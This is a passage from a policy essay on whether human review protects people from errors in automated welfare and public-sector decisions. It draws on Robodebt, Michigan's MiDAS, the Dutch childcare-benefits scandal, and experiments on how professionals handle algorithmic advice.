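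That is a serious difficulty for people who would rely on testing instead of human review. It is less severe for benefits than for police intelligence, because a panel of experienced officials can usually decide whether a claimant qualifies, and the agency can compare the AI-assisted decision with the panel's. An AI-assisted decision can still be correct by luck when the summary behind it is poor, so the panel should examine both.

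### The person behind the average

The natural objection to this view is that a test measures the average error rate without examining each person's circumstances. If software refuses 15,000 claims and 99% of those refusals are correct, it wrongly refuses 150 people. A test can estimate that number, but it cannot identify those people or show that a particular woman missed her appointment because she was at the hospital with her son.

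A system can do well in testing and still make many mistakes. An auditor who checks 300 random decisions and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. For a scheme the size of Robodebt, that could still mean almost 8,000 wrong debts. A low overall error rate can also hide a group that the system treats badly. If people with two jobs make up 5% of claimants, and the software gets 40% of their cases wrong and everyone else's right, its overall error rate is only 2%. Testers can check groups separately, but they have to think of the right groups to check.

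Huq replies that every way of making decisions, including human review, produces errors. On this view, people can fairly demand a method that makes few errors and does not concentrate them on the already disadvantaged. Hearing individual complaints can work against both aims if the wrong people complain and reviewers believe them.

This is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but it does not help the woman at the hospital. She needs someone to restore her payment, and a well-tested system only makes it less likely that she will need to ask. Carney therefore regards access to review as essential, while also arguing that it cannot control a faulty system.

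Huq's warning that appeals may add errors also depends on what the reviewer can check. Nobody can know what grade a student would have received in a cancelled exam, so a confident parent may persuade a reviewer to make a mistake. But a reviewer can use a payslip to check what someone earned in a particular fortnight, however well or badly that person argues. The case for audits over individual appeals is therefore stronger for predictions, such as credit scores, than for welfare debts.

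## Did removing caseworkers cause the harm in Robodebt?

Removing caseworkers caused part of the harm in Robodebt, as a popular account holds, but staff played a larger part in the scheme than its name suggests. Before Robodebt, caseworkers were responsible for looking for evidence such as payslips, which can settle most disputes about a welfare debt. If their removal fully explained the harm, Robodebt would be strong evidence for having a person make every adverse decision.

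### The Royal Commission's finding

The Royal Commission partly supports the popular account. It found that the automation used at the scheme's outset, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. In chapter 17 of its report, it wrote that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the Online Compliance Intervention, the phase that began in 2016. Debts based on incorrect or wrongly applied data therefore "were issued with no review". Murray and colleagues, who quote this passage, conclude that cost savings cannot justify removing human oversight altogether.

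Agencies had been automating data-matching gradually for decades, but human decision-makers still had a part in it. Robodebt broke with this practice by automating everything from the calculation to the debt notice, according to ANU's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*.

The Department of Human Services (DHS) also had figures on what it would lose by giving up manual investigation. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with the amounts calculated manually, and just over 95% of them differed, according to an official summary of the Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some of the differences may have been small or in the recipient's favour, but the Commission concluded that averaging overwhelmingly gave the wrong result. DHS therefore launched the scheme after carrying out much the kind of test that Ben Green wants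 before launch, despite the results.

The Commission's finding is narrower than the popular lesson. The Commission called the absence of a human "a key factor", which allows for others, and was describing the scheme's early automation, the Online Compliance Intervention. By late January 2017, shortly before it ended, that phase had produced averaged debts against fewer than a fifth of the people who received debts under the whole scheme. Some of the others had received their first letter during that phase, but DHS completed most of their cases under other versions of the scheme, and staff did some of the work in at least two of these.

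### Staff averaged incomes too

Before Robodebt, officers occasionally averaged a person's income. The Commission accepted that this was legitimate if they had other evidence that the person's pay was regular, because they then had reason to believe the average matched what the person had earned.

That safeguard disappeared before the online system existed. In May and June 2015, DHS tested the new process by hand on 2,600 recipients. Because most did not respond, the Commission concluded the full scheme could be expected to produce probably inaccurate debts in 60% of cases, according to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from reaching her.

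The full manual programme began in July 2015, a year before the first online cases. Although staff handled it, the department's use of averaging still rose sharply.

Staff also returned to the process after the public criticism of early 2017, when Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, required a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. From February to August 2017, DHS also paused averaging for many unfinished reviews, but it then resumed averaging and continued until November 2019. The Commission accepted that Tudge wanted to make the system work better, but found that he was not open to changing its fundamental features.

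Officers could do little good if the department limited what they were allowed to check. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist that colleagues were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence that the person or their employer had already provided. If a woman had sent in her payslips two years earlier, the officer handling her debt would have had to ignore them.

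It helps to separate who makes the decision from what evidence they use:

| | Uses evidence of actual fortnightly pay | Averages the annual figure if nobody provides better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Caseworker** | Usual practice before 2015 | Manual programme of 2015 to 2016 |
| **Software** | Possible in principle now that employers report pay each payday | Online Compliance Intervention |

Both versions in the right-hand column were unlawful, because a caseworker who approved an income average without evidence of fortnightly pay made the same legal error as the software.

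DHS chose to stop collecting the evidence. In an internal proposal from June 2014, DHS staff recognised that existing policy did not allow such wide use of averaging. They suggested overcoming this by promoting the plan as a way to reduce the burden on third parties, presumably the employers whom officers used to contact. The department could have automated the letters and arithmetic while still asking employers for fortnightly figures, though it would have saved much less money.

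### The people who noticed

Caseworkers are also supposed to report problems, and in Robodebt several people did. Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, worried that the new process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then her director. In January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, emailed staff to assure them that the way the department assessed income had not changed. Taylor replied that Campbell was "being misled", The Canberra Times reported. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

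Officials with more influence had objected before the scheme began. In January 2015 an official at the Department of Social Services (DSS) strongly advised against the plan in an email that the head of DSS later called "excellent advice". Within a week, Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, had removed every reference to averaging, and to the need for new legislation, from the draft brief for the minister. The brief again mentioned the need for legislation by the time the minister signed it.

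In January 2017, DHS still had no legal advice on the scheme's use of averaging, and its acting head asked for some. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on the request because she was concerned that the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, might learn that it was unlawful.

Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission has since examined six people the Royal Commission referred to it. Its report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Withnell intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 and that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct but referred neither person for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. It found that the other four, including Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

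Lazarus suggests that so many people saw the flaws and still accepted the system's results because people find uncertainty hard to tolerate. This may explain why some officials trusted the figures, but not why officials removed references to averaging from a brief or misled an investigator. SBS reported that an inquiry into breaches of the public service's code of conduct blamed an intimidating senior leadership and found that people at DHS often saw criticism as delaying the government's policy.

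Tribunal members had more power than the caseworkers because they could cancel a debt, and several did so on the ground that an average is not evidence of actual income. DHS should have either appealed against these rulings or stopped averaging. Instead it obtained other evidence in each of those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Ignoring them was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The members had no power to stop the department from using averaging in other people's cases.

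### Was Robodebt a technological failure?

Paul Henman, who studies digital government at the University of Queensland, argued in 2025 that Robodebt was not a technological failure. Much of the evidence supports him. The scheme's software had faults, but the averaging at its centre worked as officials intended, and they had already used the method without the online system. Anton van den Hengel, who objected to blaming artificial intelligence, called the scheme "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale" (quoted in Bushell-Embling, 2023, *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*). Graycar and Masters (2021) go further in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, where they call the process malign and say they believe it was meant, directly or collaterally, to harm and stigmatise people on welfare.

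Other scholars give technology a larger role. In *Robodebt*, Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) present the scheme as a prime example of a failed IT project, although the version they published a year later has "socio-technical" in its title. Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, blames both the algorithm and the policies behind it for the wildly inaccurate results.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a failure of technology. If it means software that does not do what its designers wanted, Henman is right about averaging. But software that works as intended can still make a bad policy much more harmful, because it may allow the policy to be applied to far more people. The phrase "applied at scale" implies this. To decide how much difference the missing caseworkers made, it is more useful to consider separately how automation affected the share of cases that were wrong, the number of cases,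 and the chance that someone would notice the errors.

The 2014 comparison suggests that the share of wrong debts rose sharply when DHS replaced investigation with averaging. Automation itself seems to have raised it less. The online system sometimes duplicated or deleted income, and a person reading the file might have caught these errors. But a caseworker who had to average the incomes of people who didn't reply would have got most of those cases wrong too.

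Automation's largest effect was probably on the number of cases. If officers had kept to their old rate of about 20,000 files a year and wrongly averaged income in every one, they would have processed about 88,000 between July 2015 and November 2019, whereas Robodebt raised 794,000 debts.

A requirement for human approval would have limited the number of debts only if each approval took a long time. The old rate was low because officers contacted people and wrote to employers. At ten minutes each, about 17 full-time staff could have approved all 794,000 Robodebt debts over the life of the scheme.

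Automation had mixed effects on the chance that someone would notice the wrong debts. If a recipient didn't reply to the letter, the online system could raise a debt without any official seeing how odd the case was. But the volume of wrong debts made the problem public quickly. Criticism gathered momentum in December 2016, about three months after the full online launch, although staff had been averaging incomes on a large scale since July 2015. The people in charge knew about the problem for almost three years before they stopped.

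### Michigan's unemployment fraud cases

Robodebt has no two groups of cases that differed only in whether a person checked them. Michigan's fraud-detection program MiDAS, which Huq discusses, comes closer because it decided some cases automatically and referred others to an investigator. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the state's later review of both groups.

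The agency reversed 85% of the findings that the program had made alone, but 44% of those that an investigator had handled. (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.) If the investigators were responsible for the whole difference, having them also handle the 40,195 computer-only cases would have prevented about 16,500 wrong findings and left about 17,700.

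The true effect could be larger or smaller, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. The program may have referred cases with stronger evidence of fraud, and those findings would have held up better whatever the investigators did. Or it may have referred the hardest cases, which would mean the investigators did better than the figures show. The comparison also leaves out 4,955 cases that had already been through an appeal.

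Most people whose cases were reversed also still owed money. They had received benefits to which they were not entitled, but had not intended to commit fraud. Wage records cannot show whether someone meant to deceive the agency, so an investigator who talks to the claimant has a clear advantage over a program. The advantage would be smaller in Robodebt, where DHS had to establish earnings rather than intent.

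The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim results, published in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), show that by May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of the cases that staff had handled and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and treated the average as proof that they had worked in weeks when they reported no wages. This was much the same mistake as Robodebt's, and staff involvement had not prevented it.

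The agency had therefore reversed findings in about 34% of the staff-handled cases reviewed by then because of averaging, and in about 13% for all other reasons. It reversed a finding based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were reluctant to do, so some of the people in these cases may have worked in the weeks in question. But if the same pattern held in the remaining cases, a ban on averaging would have removed most of the wrong findings that the investigators left in place.

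The same figures also show the value of contacting people. The agency reversed about 1,000 findings because it reached the claimant and learned something new. The original investigators either had not reached the claimant or had not obtained that information.

In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. Its experience is reasonable evidence that involving a person reduces false accusations of fraud, although nobody can say by how much. It also suggests that staff will repeat a bad inference in thousands of cases if their agency's normal method includes it.

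### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Officials took part throughout a Dutch scandal that was at least as destructive as Robodebt. The Dutch tax office paid parents an allowance towards childcare. Over more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters or made them repay far too much. A missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill could lead officials to reclaim the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

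From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a self-learning program to score the risk of applications and choose which to examine more closely. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official then examined each chosen application by hand, but did not know why the program had given it a high score, and so could not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. Officials also ran their own fraud investigations, in which they stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency.

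The demands for full repayment came from a strict reading of the law. Officials applied this reading in case after case, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. Many parents reached a human decision-maker with the power to help them, but still lost. As in Australia, an internal warning had little effect. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised that the office had acted unlawfully in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

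The Dutch case shows that human involvement is not enough to prevent mass harm. It does not show that human involvement is useless, because there is no similar group of parents whose cases a computer decided alone. Officials with less freedom to pursue their suspicions might have done less damage, and a fully automated system that applied the same strict rule might have done more. The case also does not show what would happen if officials had to consider whether a demand was proportionate, because for years the tax office and the courts held that the law did not allow this.

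### What a mandatory caseworker would have changed

A caseworker's effect in Robodebt would have depended on what DHS required the caseworker to do. If DHS had kept its rules and only added an official to approve each debt, an attentive official could have caught income that the software had counted twice. The official might also have questioned a case like Deanna Amato's, in which a student claimed benefits for only half the year, and, if allowed to look, could have found payslips that people had already sent in.

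A caseworker who read the files might also have recognised people who were in no state to deal with a debt. One man who died by suicide had told DHS of suicidal thoughts in 2015, and the Royal Commission found that his record should have carried a warning marker. Nobody can know whether a caseworker would have prevented his death, but one who saw his history could have stopped the demands and arranged for someone to contact him.

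An official with these limited duties could have done little for the many people who never replied. The file would have contained an annual figure from the employer, and the official would have been told to average it. The official might have suspected, as Colleen Taylor did, that the result was wrong, but would have had no way to correct it.

Caseworkers with the duties that officers had before 2015 would have prevented most of the false debts, because they could not have raised a debt without evidence of the person's real earnings. They would also have kept the scheme small, since hiring enough of them to investigate every case quickly would have used up much of the expected savings. The government would probably have had to abandon the plan or limit it to the largest discrepancies.

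But DHS already had caseworkers with those duties, and removed the duties because they limited the savings. A caseworker could not have stopped ministers from wanting those savings, or senior officials from hiding the use of income averaging from Cabinet and the legal doubts from the Ombudsman. If the duty to investigate had existed only in the department's own instructions, the same officials could have changed it again. To protect people, the duty would have needed to be in legislation, so that a debt raised without evidence of actual fortnightly earnings had no legal force. The Social Security Act already required much of this, and DHS ignored it for more than four years because nobody with the power to stop the scheme enforced it.

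## Do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

A legal duty to investigate protects people only if the official can tell a wrong result from a right one. In experiments, reviewers miss many of a machine's errors and reverse some of its correct results. They do better when they have evidence of their own to compare with the output.

### The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals in fields where European law calls for human oversight of AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023, half from banking and half from human resources.

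The researchers paid 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant added numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and decided how much of an investment to return to a lender, which stood in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained software to predict from personal details who would perform well.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. They saw the applicants' age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if their choices performed well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" program that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the program could lead them to discriminate.

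The professionals were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair program showed no such preference, while those who used the generic program favoured men. The generic program also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. Its bias affected decisions even though the professionals had received a warning and could override the program.

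But the professionals often went against the software's suggestions. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more often than chance. Most of them would have earned more by following either program every time. They lost most of the benefit of the software's accuracy, and its bias still affected their choices. Psychologists call reluctance to use good advice from software "algorithm aversion", and Gaudeul and colleagues think this describes their participants better than "automation bias" does.

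The experiment was a hard test of oversight because the professionals could not investigate a case by calling the applicant or asking for a document. There was also no agreed right answer about fairness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* notes that the Act expects overseers to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, but that a supplier's statistical measure of fairness may not match discrimination law, which depends heavily on context.

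### Caseworkers and teachers shown wrong answers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food benefits under a US programme called SNAP. The caseworkers had four years of experience on average. Government staff make the final decisions on applications.

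Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the benefit rules, based on real agency mistakes. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's answer beside each question. The researchers had written these answers in advance to control how many were right.

| Share of the chatbot's answers that were right | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
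| 53% to 73% | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot raised caseworkers' average accuracy, because the questions were hard and many of its answers were still right. But on the questions that caseworkers could best handle alone, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by about two-thirds. People who would probably have known the rule abandoned it when the chatbot suggested something else.

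The caseworkers trusted the chatbot too little on the hardest questions. The control group got 22% of these questions right. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always correct got 65%, although they could have scored 100% by always agreeing with it. They seem to have been unable to tell when the chatbot's answers were better than their own.

The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the results show what people catch from memory. An official with a policy manual and half an hour per file should do better, but one with two minutes per file also has to rely largely on memory.

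*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The pupil deserved 8 in one version, with four answers right, and 2 in the other, with one right. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI system had.

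When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the correct grade on average. Those who thought it came from AI ended up 1.6 points away. After adjusting for other differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the average error by 0.3 points, or 22%. The label made no significant difference when the proposed grade was too generous.

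The teachers were readier to accept an undeserved low grade from a machine than from a colleague. This is discouraging for the review of adverse decisions, because an undeserved low grade resembles a wrongful refusal. But the belief that a machine had set the grade explains only a small part of what the teachers missed. Even when they thought a person had made a three-point mistake, and had the right answers in front of them, they left about half of it uncorrected. People anchor on the first figure they see, and a caseworker who takes over a colleague's file may do the same.

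### What changed after the early experiments

Much of the pessimism about human oversight began with experiments on members of the public. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict how criminal defendants would behave, with and without a computer's risk score. The score improved people's predictions, but those predictions were still less accurate than the score alone. People also used the score differently for Black and white defendants. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) discusses such findings before presenting its own, more encouraging evidence.

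In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in the kind of decisions public officials make. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment with 904 Dutch citizens, however, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group to which the person being assessed belonged. The researchers did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

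In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

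An average across such different tasks is a poor guide to a particular office. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Many of those that found it paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find it used experts on tasks that resembled their own jobs. Studies that did find automation bias among such experts had much weaker evidence for it.

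*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that 9.0% of participants from the general public followed wrong advice from an algorithm, compared with 3.9% of participants from the US Military Academy at West Point on the same task. The two groups differ in more than training, so the gap does not show that training would lower the public's rate to West Point's.

The newer work therefore shifts some of the concern from professionals blindly agreeing with a computer to professionals disagreeing with it in the wrong cases. The bankers and the benefits caseworkers both accepted bad suggestions and rejected good ones, so a useful measure of review has to count both mistakes.

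### Hit rates and false alarms

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of wrong decisions they reverse, and their false-alarm rate is the share of right decisions they reverse. An official who approves everything scores 0% on both, and one who reverses everything scores 100% on both, but neither is telling wrong decisions from right ones.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 2,000 wrong. A reviewer who checks them all with a hit rate of 60% corrects 1,200 of those errors. If the reviewer also has a false-alarm rate of 10%, they wrongly reverse 800 of the 8,000 correct decisions. Reviewing all 10,000 files therefore reduces the number of errors by a fifth, from 2,000 to 1,600.

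If the reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, review removes 600 errors and still adds 800. The agency ends up with 2,200 errors, compared with 2,000 without review.

| Errors by the system | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60% | 10% | 1,200 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 2,000 | 30% | 10% | 600 | 800 | 2,200 |
| 500 | 60% | 10% | 300 | 950 | 1,150 |

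Review reduces the number of errors only if

*hit rate × number of wrong decisions > false-alarm rate × number of right decisions.*

When a machine makes four right decisions for each wrong one, reviewers reduce the total number of errors only if their hit rate is more than four times their false-alarm rate. In this example, they break even at a hit rate of 40%.

In the last row of the table, the reviewer is as good as the one in the first row, but the system is better and makes only 500 errors. Review now more than doubles the number of errors, because there are many more right decisions to reverse by mistake than wrong ones to correct. With a hit rate of 60%, this reviewer would need a false-alarm rate below about 3% to reduce errors.

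Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors when the system improves, because the errors that remain can be the hardest to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested this with face recognition software, which sometimes matches photographs of two different people. Stricter matching thresholds produced fewer false matches, but the remaining pairs looked more alike. At the strictest threshold, reviewers' detection rate was less than half the rate at lower thresholds. The detection rate also varied between algorithms that were about equally accurate, so an agency cannot use the software's error rate alone to predict how well its staff will catch mistakes.

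If the 10,000 decisions are all refusals, the reviewer with a 30% hit rate pays 600 people who qualify and 800 who don't. The review is still worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than a third worse than a wrongful payment.

### The call screeners of Allegheny County

The best-known evidence in favour of human review comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. People there ring a hotline to report that a child may be at risk, and call screeners decide whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave the screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns hundreds of pieces of official data about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool also labels the highest-risk calls "mandatory", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to leave such a call uninvestigated.

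The county later discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores wrongly. Database queries had returned zeros instead of real information, such as a family's earlier contact with child protection. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017. Their data covered 11,802 reports, including some from before the tool was introduced.

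The screeners were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but in only about 30% of the others. When a family should have had the "mandatory" label, the screeners were just as likely to send an investigator even if the fault had lowered the score by more than 12 points.

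Visits to the families supported these judgements. Among investigated families in the same band of scores, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The screeners were less good at noticing scores that were too high, and clearly treated these cases differently only in the highest band. They investigated 66% of all calls that displayed the "mandatory" label, and 57% of those that displayed it only because of the fault. So they overrode 43% of the wrong labels and somewhat less than 34% of the right ones. If we take the corrected label as the truth, they had a modest hit rate and a high false-alarm rate. But the corrected label is only a prediction, and screeners sometimes had good reasons to override it, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

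This difference matters for debts and refusals. A false debt is more like a risk score that is too high, which puts a family under investigation without good reason, than one that is too low, which misses a child in danger. The screeners' strongest results were on scores that were too low. An official under pressure to recover money also has less reason to look for people who owe nothing than a hotline worker has to look for a child in danger.

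The screeners did use the tool's score. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool was introduced, but the share of the highest-risk families they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They still noticed many of the tool's worst failures, which was unexpected given the laboratory results. Because the study examined past events rather than a planned experiment, it cannot show which feature of the office made this possible.

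Other field studies of child protection are also fairly positive. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a trial with hundreds of social workers and concludes that human oversight of an algorithm can make decisions more efficient and more equitable. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomly varied whether supervisors saw a risk score in 4,752 cases in Northampton County. When supervisors saw the score, they directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Rittenhouse (2026) found that Allegheny's tool had narrowed the gap between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home.

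These results show that officials can use scores well. They are weaker evidence that officials can catch a wrong score, because only the Allegheny fault allowed researchers to compare wrong scores with corrected ones.

### What makes a reviewer better or worse

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well mainly because they had independent information. The screeners heard the call and could open the original records, even when the tool had misread them. A screener who had seen only the score could not have known that it was calculated from values wrongly entered as zero.

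An experiment with radiologists supports this. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists either an AI prediction, background information about the patient that the AI lacked, or both. The background information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not, on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and also counted the same evidence twice. If a doctor and a program both react to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is not much stronger evidence than either opinion alone.

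For a welfare debt, a payslip is independent of the software's average in this sense, but a second screen showing the same average is not.

Reviewers need time to use such information, and the Allegheny screeners had enough. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research showing that people rely more on a computer's recommendation when they are short of time or the task is complex. Heavy workloads have a similar effect in practice, because reading the original records is the easiest part of an official's job to skip.

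They had also learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced staff at a child-abuse hotline followed the tool's scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions without the tool. The newer staff may have been right to follow the scores, but the pattern fits the Attorney-General's Department's warning that automation can erode officials' skills.

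Many reviewers focus on striking outputs, though knowing how a system fails should help them decide where to look. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. A reviewer with that habit would catch an absurdly high debt but miss a mistaken one that looked believable.

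Finally, a reviewer must be free to disagree in practice as well as on paper. Allegheny's screeners overrode about a third of the "mandatory" labels, although each override required a supervisor's approval. The 13 professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were more cautious. They saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

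A Swiss field experiment shows how supervision can change what officials do with a prediction. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) studied 86 caseworkers at job centres in the canton of Fribourg, who handled 3,183 unemployed people in 2013 and 2014. The caseworkers saw predictions of how long a randomly chosen half of these people would be out of work. The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people with long predicted spells of unemployment, but they gave more to people with short ones and became more likely to invite them to a second meeting within a month.

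Arni and Körtner attribute this to supervisors' new ability to compare each result with the prediction. If someone who was predicted to find work quickly was still unemployed months later, the caseworker looked bad. They also cite research on bail, in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendation partly because doing so protected them from blame if the defendant reoffended. Officials who review debts face a similar choice, since they can be blamed for wrongly overriding the computer but are safe if they agree with it, even when it is wrong.

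### Which remedies researchers have tested

The easiest remedy is to warn people that the system makes mistakes. A general warning makes them more suspicious but doesn't tell them which results to suspect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. The warned group also adopted less of the program's bias. But both groups gave similar estimates of how often the program was wrong, and the warning may have made people more willing to say they had noticed errors. In the European Commission's experiment, the warning did not prevent discrimination at all.

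Explanations have had mixed results. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness led people to make fairer parole decisions. The professionals in the Commission's experiment also saw an explanation, which showed the program's grade for each characteristic, including gender. They could see that an applicant had lost points for being a woman, but the program still influenced them. Allegheny's screeners had no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think one might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged the screeners from opening the original records because they had a summary on the screen.

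Holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias in some earlier experiments, according to the same review. The Swiss results suggest that an agency must be careful about what it holds reviewers accountable for. If supervisors judge reviewers by how closely they match the computer, accountability will lead reviewers to agree with it.

Improving the system has had the largest measured effect. In the food-benefits experiment, the best chatbots raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points over the control group, while the worst raised them by 8. In the Commission's experiment, removing gender from the program did more for equal treatment than letting reviewers override its decisions. This supports testing the system rather than relying on the reviewer, though further improvements to the chatbot helped caseworkers less and less once about 80% of its answers were right.

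Another approach is to divide the cases between people and software. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine their own evidence with the AI's properly, a hospital should send each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. For benefits, that could mean letting software settle the simple claims and having officials decide the difficult ones from the original documents, without first seeing a recommended answer they might anchor on.

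Software can also flag possible errors for people to check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system that flags suspicious food-benefit payments across the United States. If reviewers looked only at flagged cases and corrected 60% of the real errors among them, 17 jurisdictions would reach the target for payment errors. If they corrected all of them, 21 would. When staff also reviewed some unflagged cases, the figures rose to 24 and 27. More jurisdictions therefore reached the target when reviewers corrected 60% of flagged errors and also checked some unflagged cases than when they corrected every flagged error but checked nothing else. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that four out of five flags are real errors.

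The professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right, but the researchers tested neither. An agency could provide that feedback for welfare debts by obtaining payslips for a sample of cases after officials have decided them. A bank would find this harder because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

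## Do wronged people ask for review?

When cases are reviewed only on request, even an excellent reviewer sees only the cases that people bring. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, review on request worked better than a hurried check of every file only if more than half of the wronged people asked for it. Robodebt is an unusually good test of that condition because the government later conceded that it had no lawful basis for debts raised from averages alone.

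People drop out at every step of seeking a review. The student who owes nothing but receives a demand for A$2,925 has to learn that software calculated the debt, understand how, find evidence of what she really earned, ask for a review and wait for the answer. She may also have to pay in the meantime.

### Learning that software decided

People will usually struggle to find out whether an Australian agency automates its decisions. In October 2025 the information regulator, OAIC, tested whether a member of the public could find this out through fairly simple searches of the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate (*Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, 2026). Four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None of the 23 had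 published a policy or guidelines on automation, and even the four that disclosed it were unclear about how they used it.

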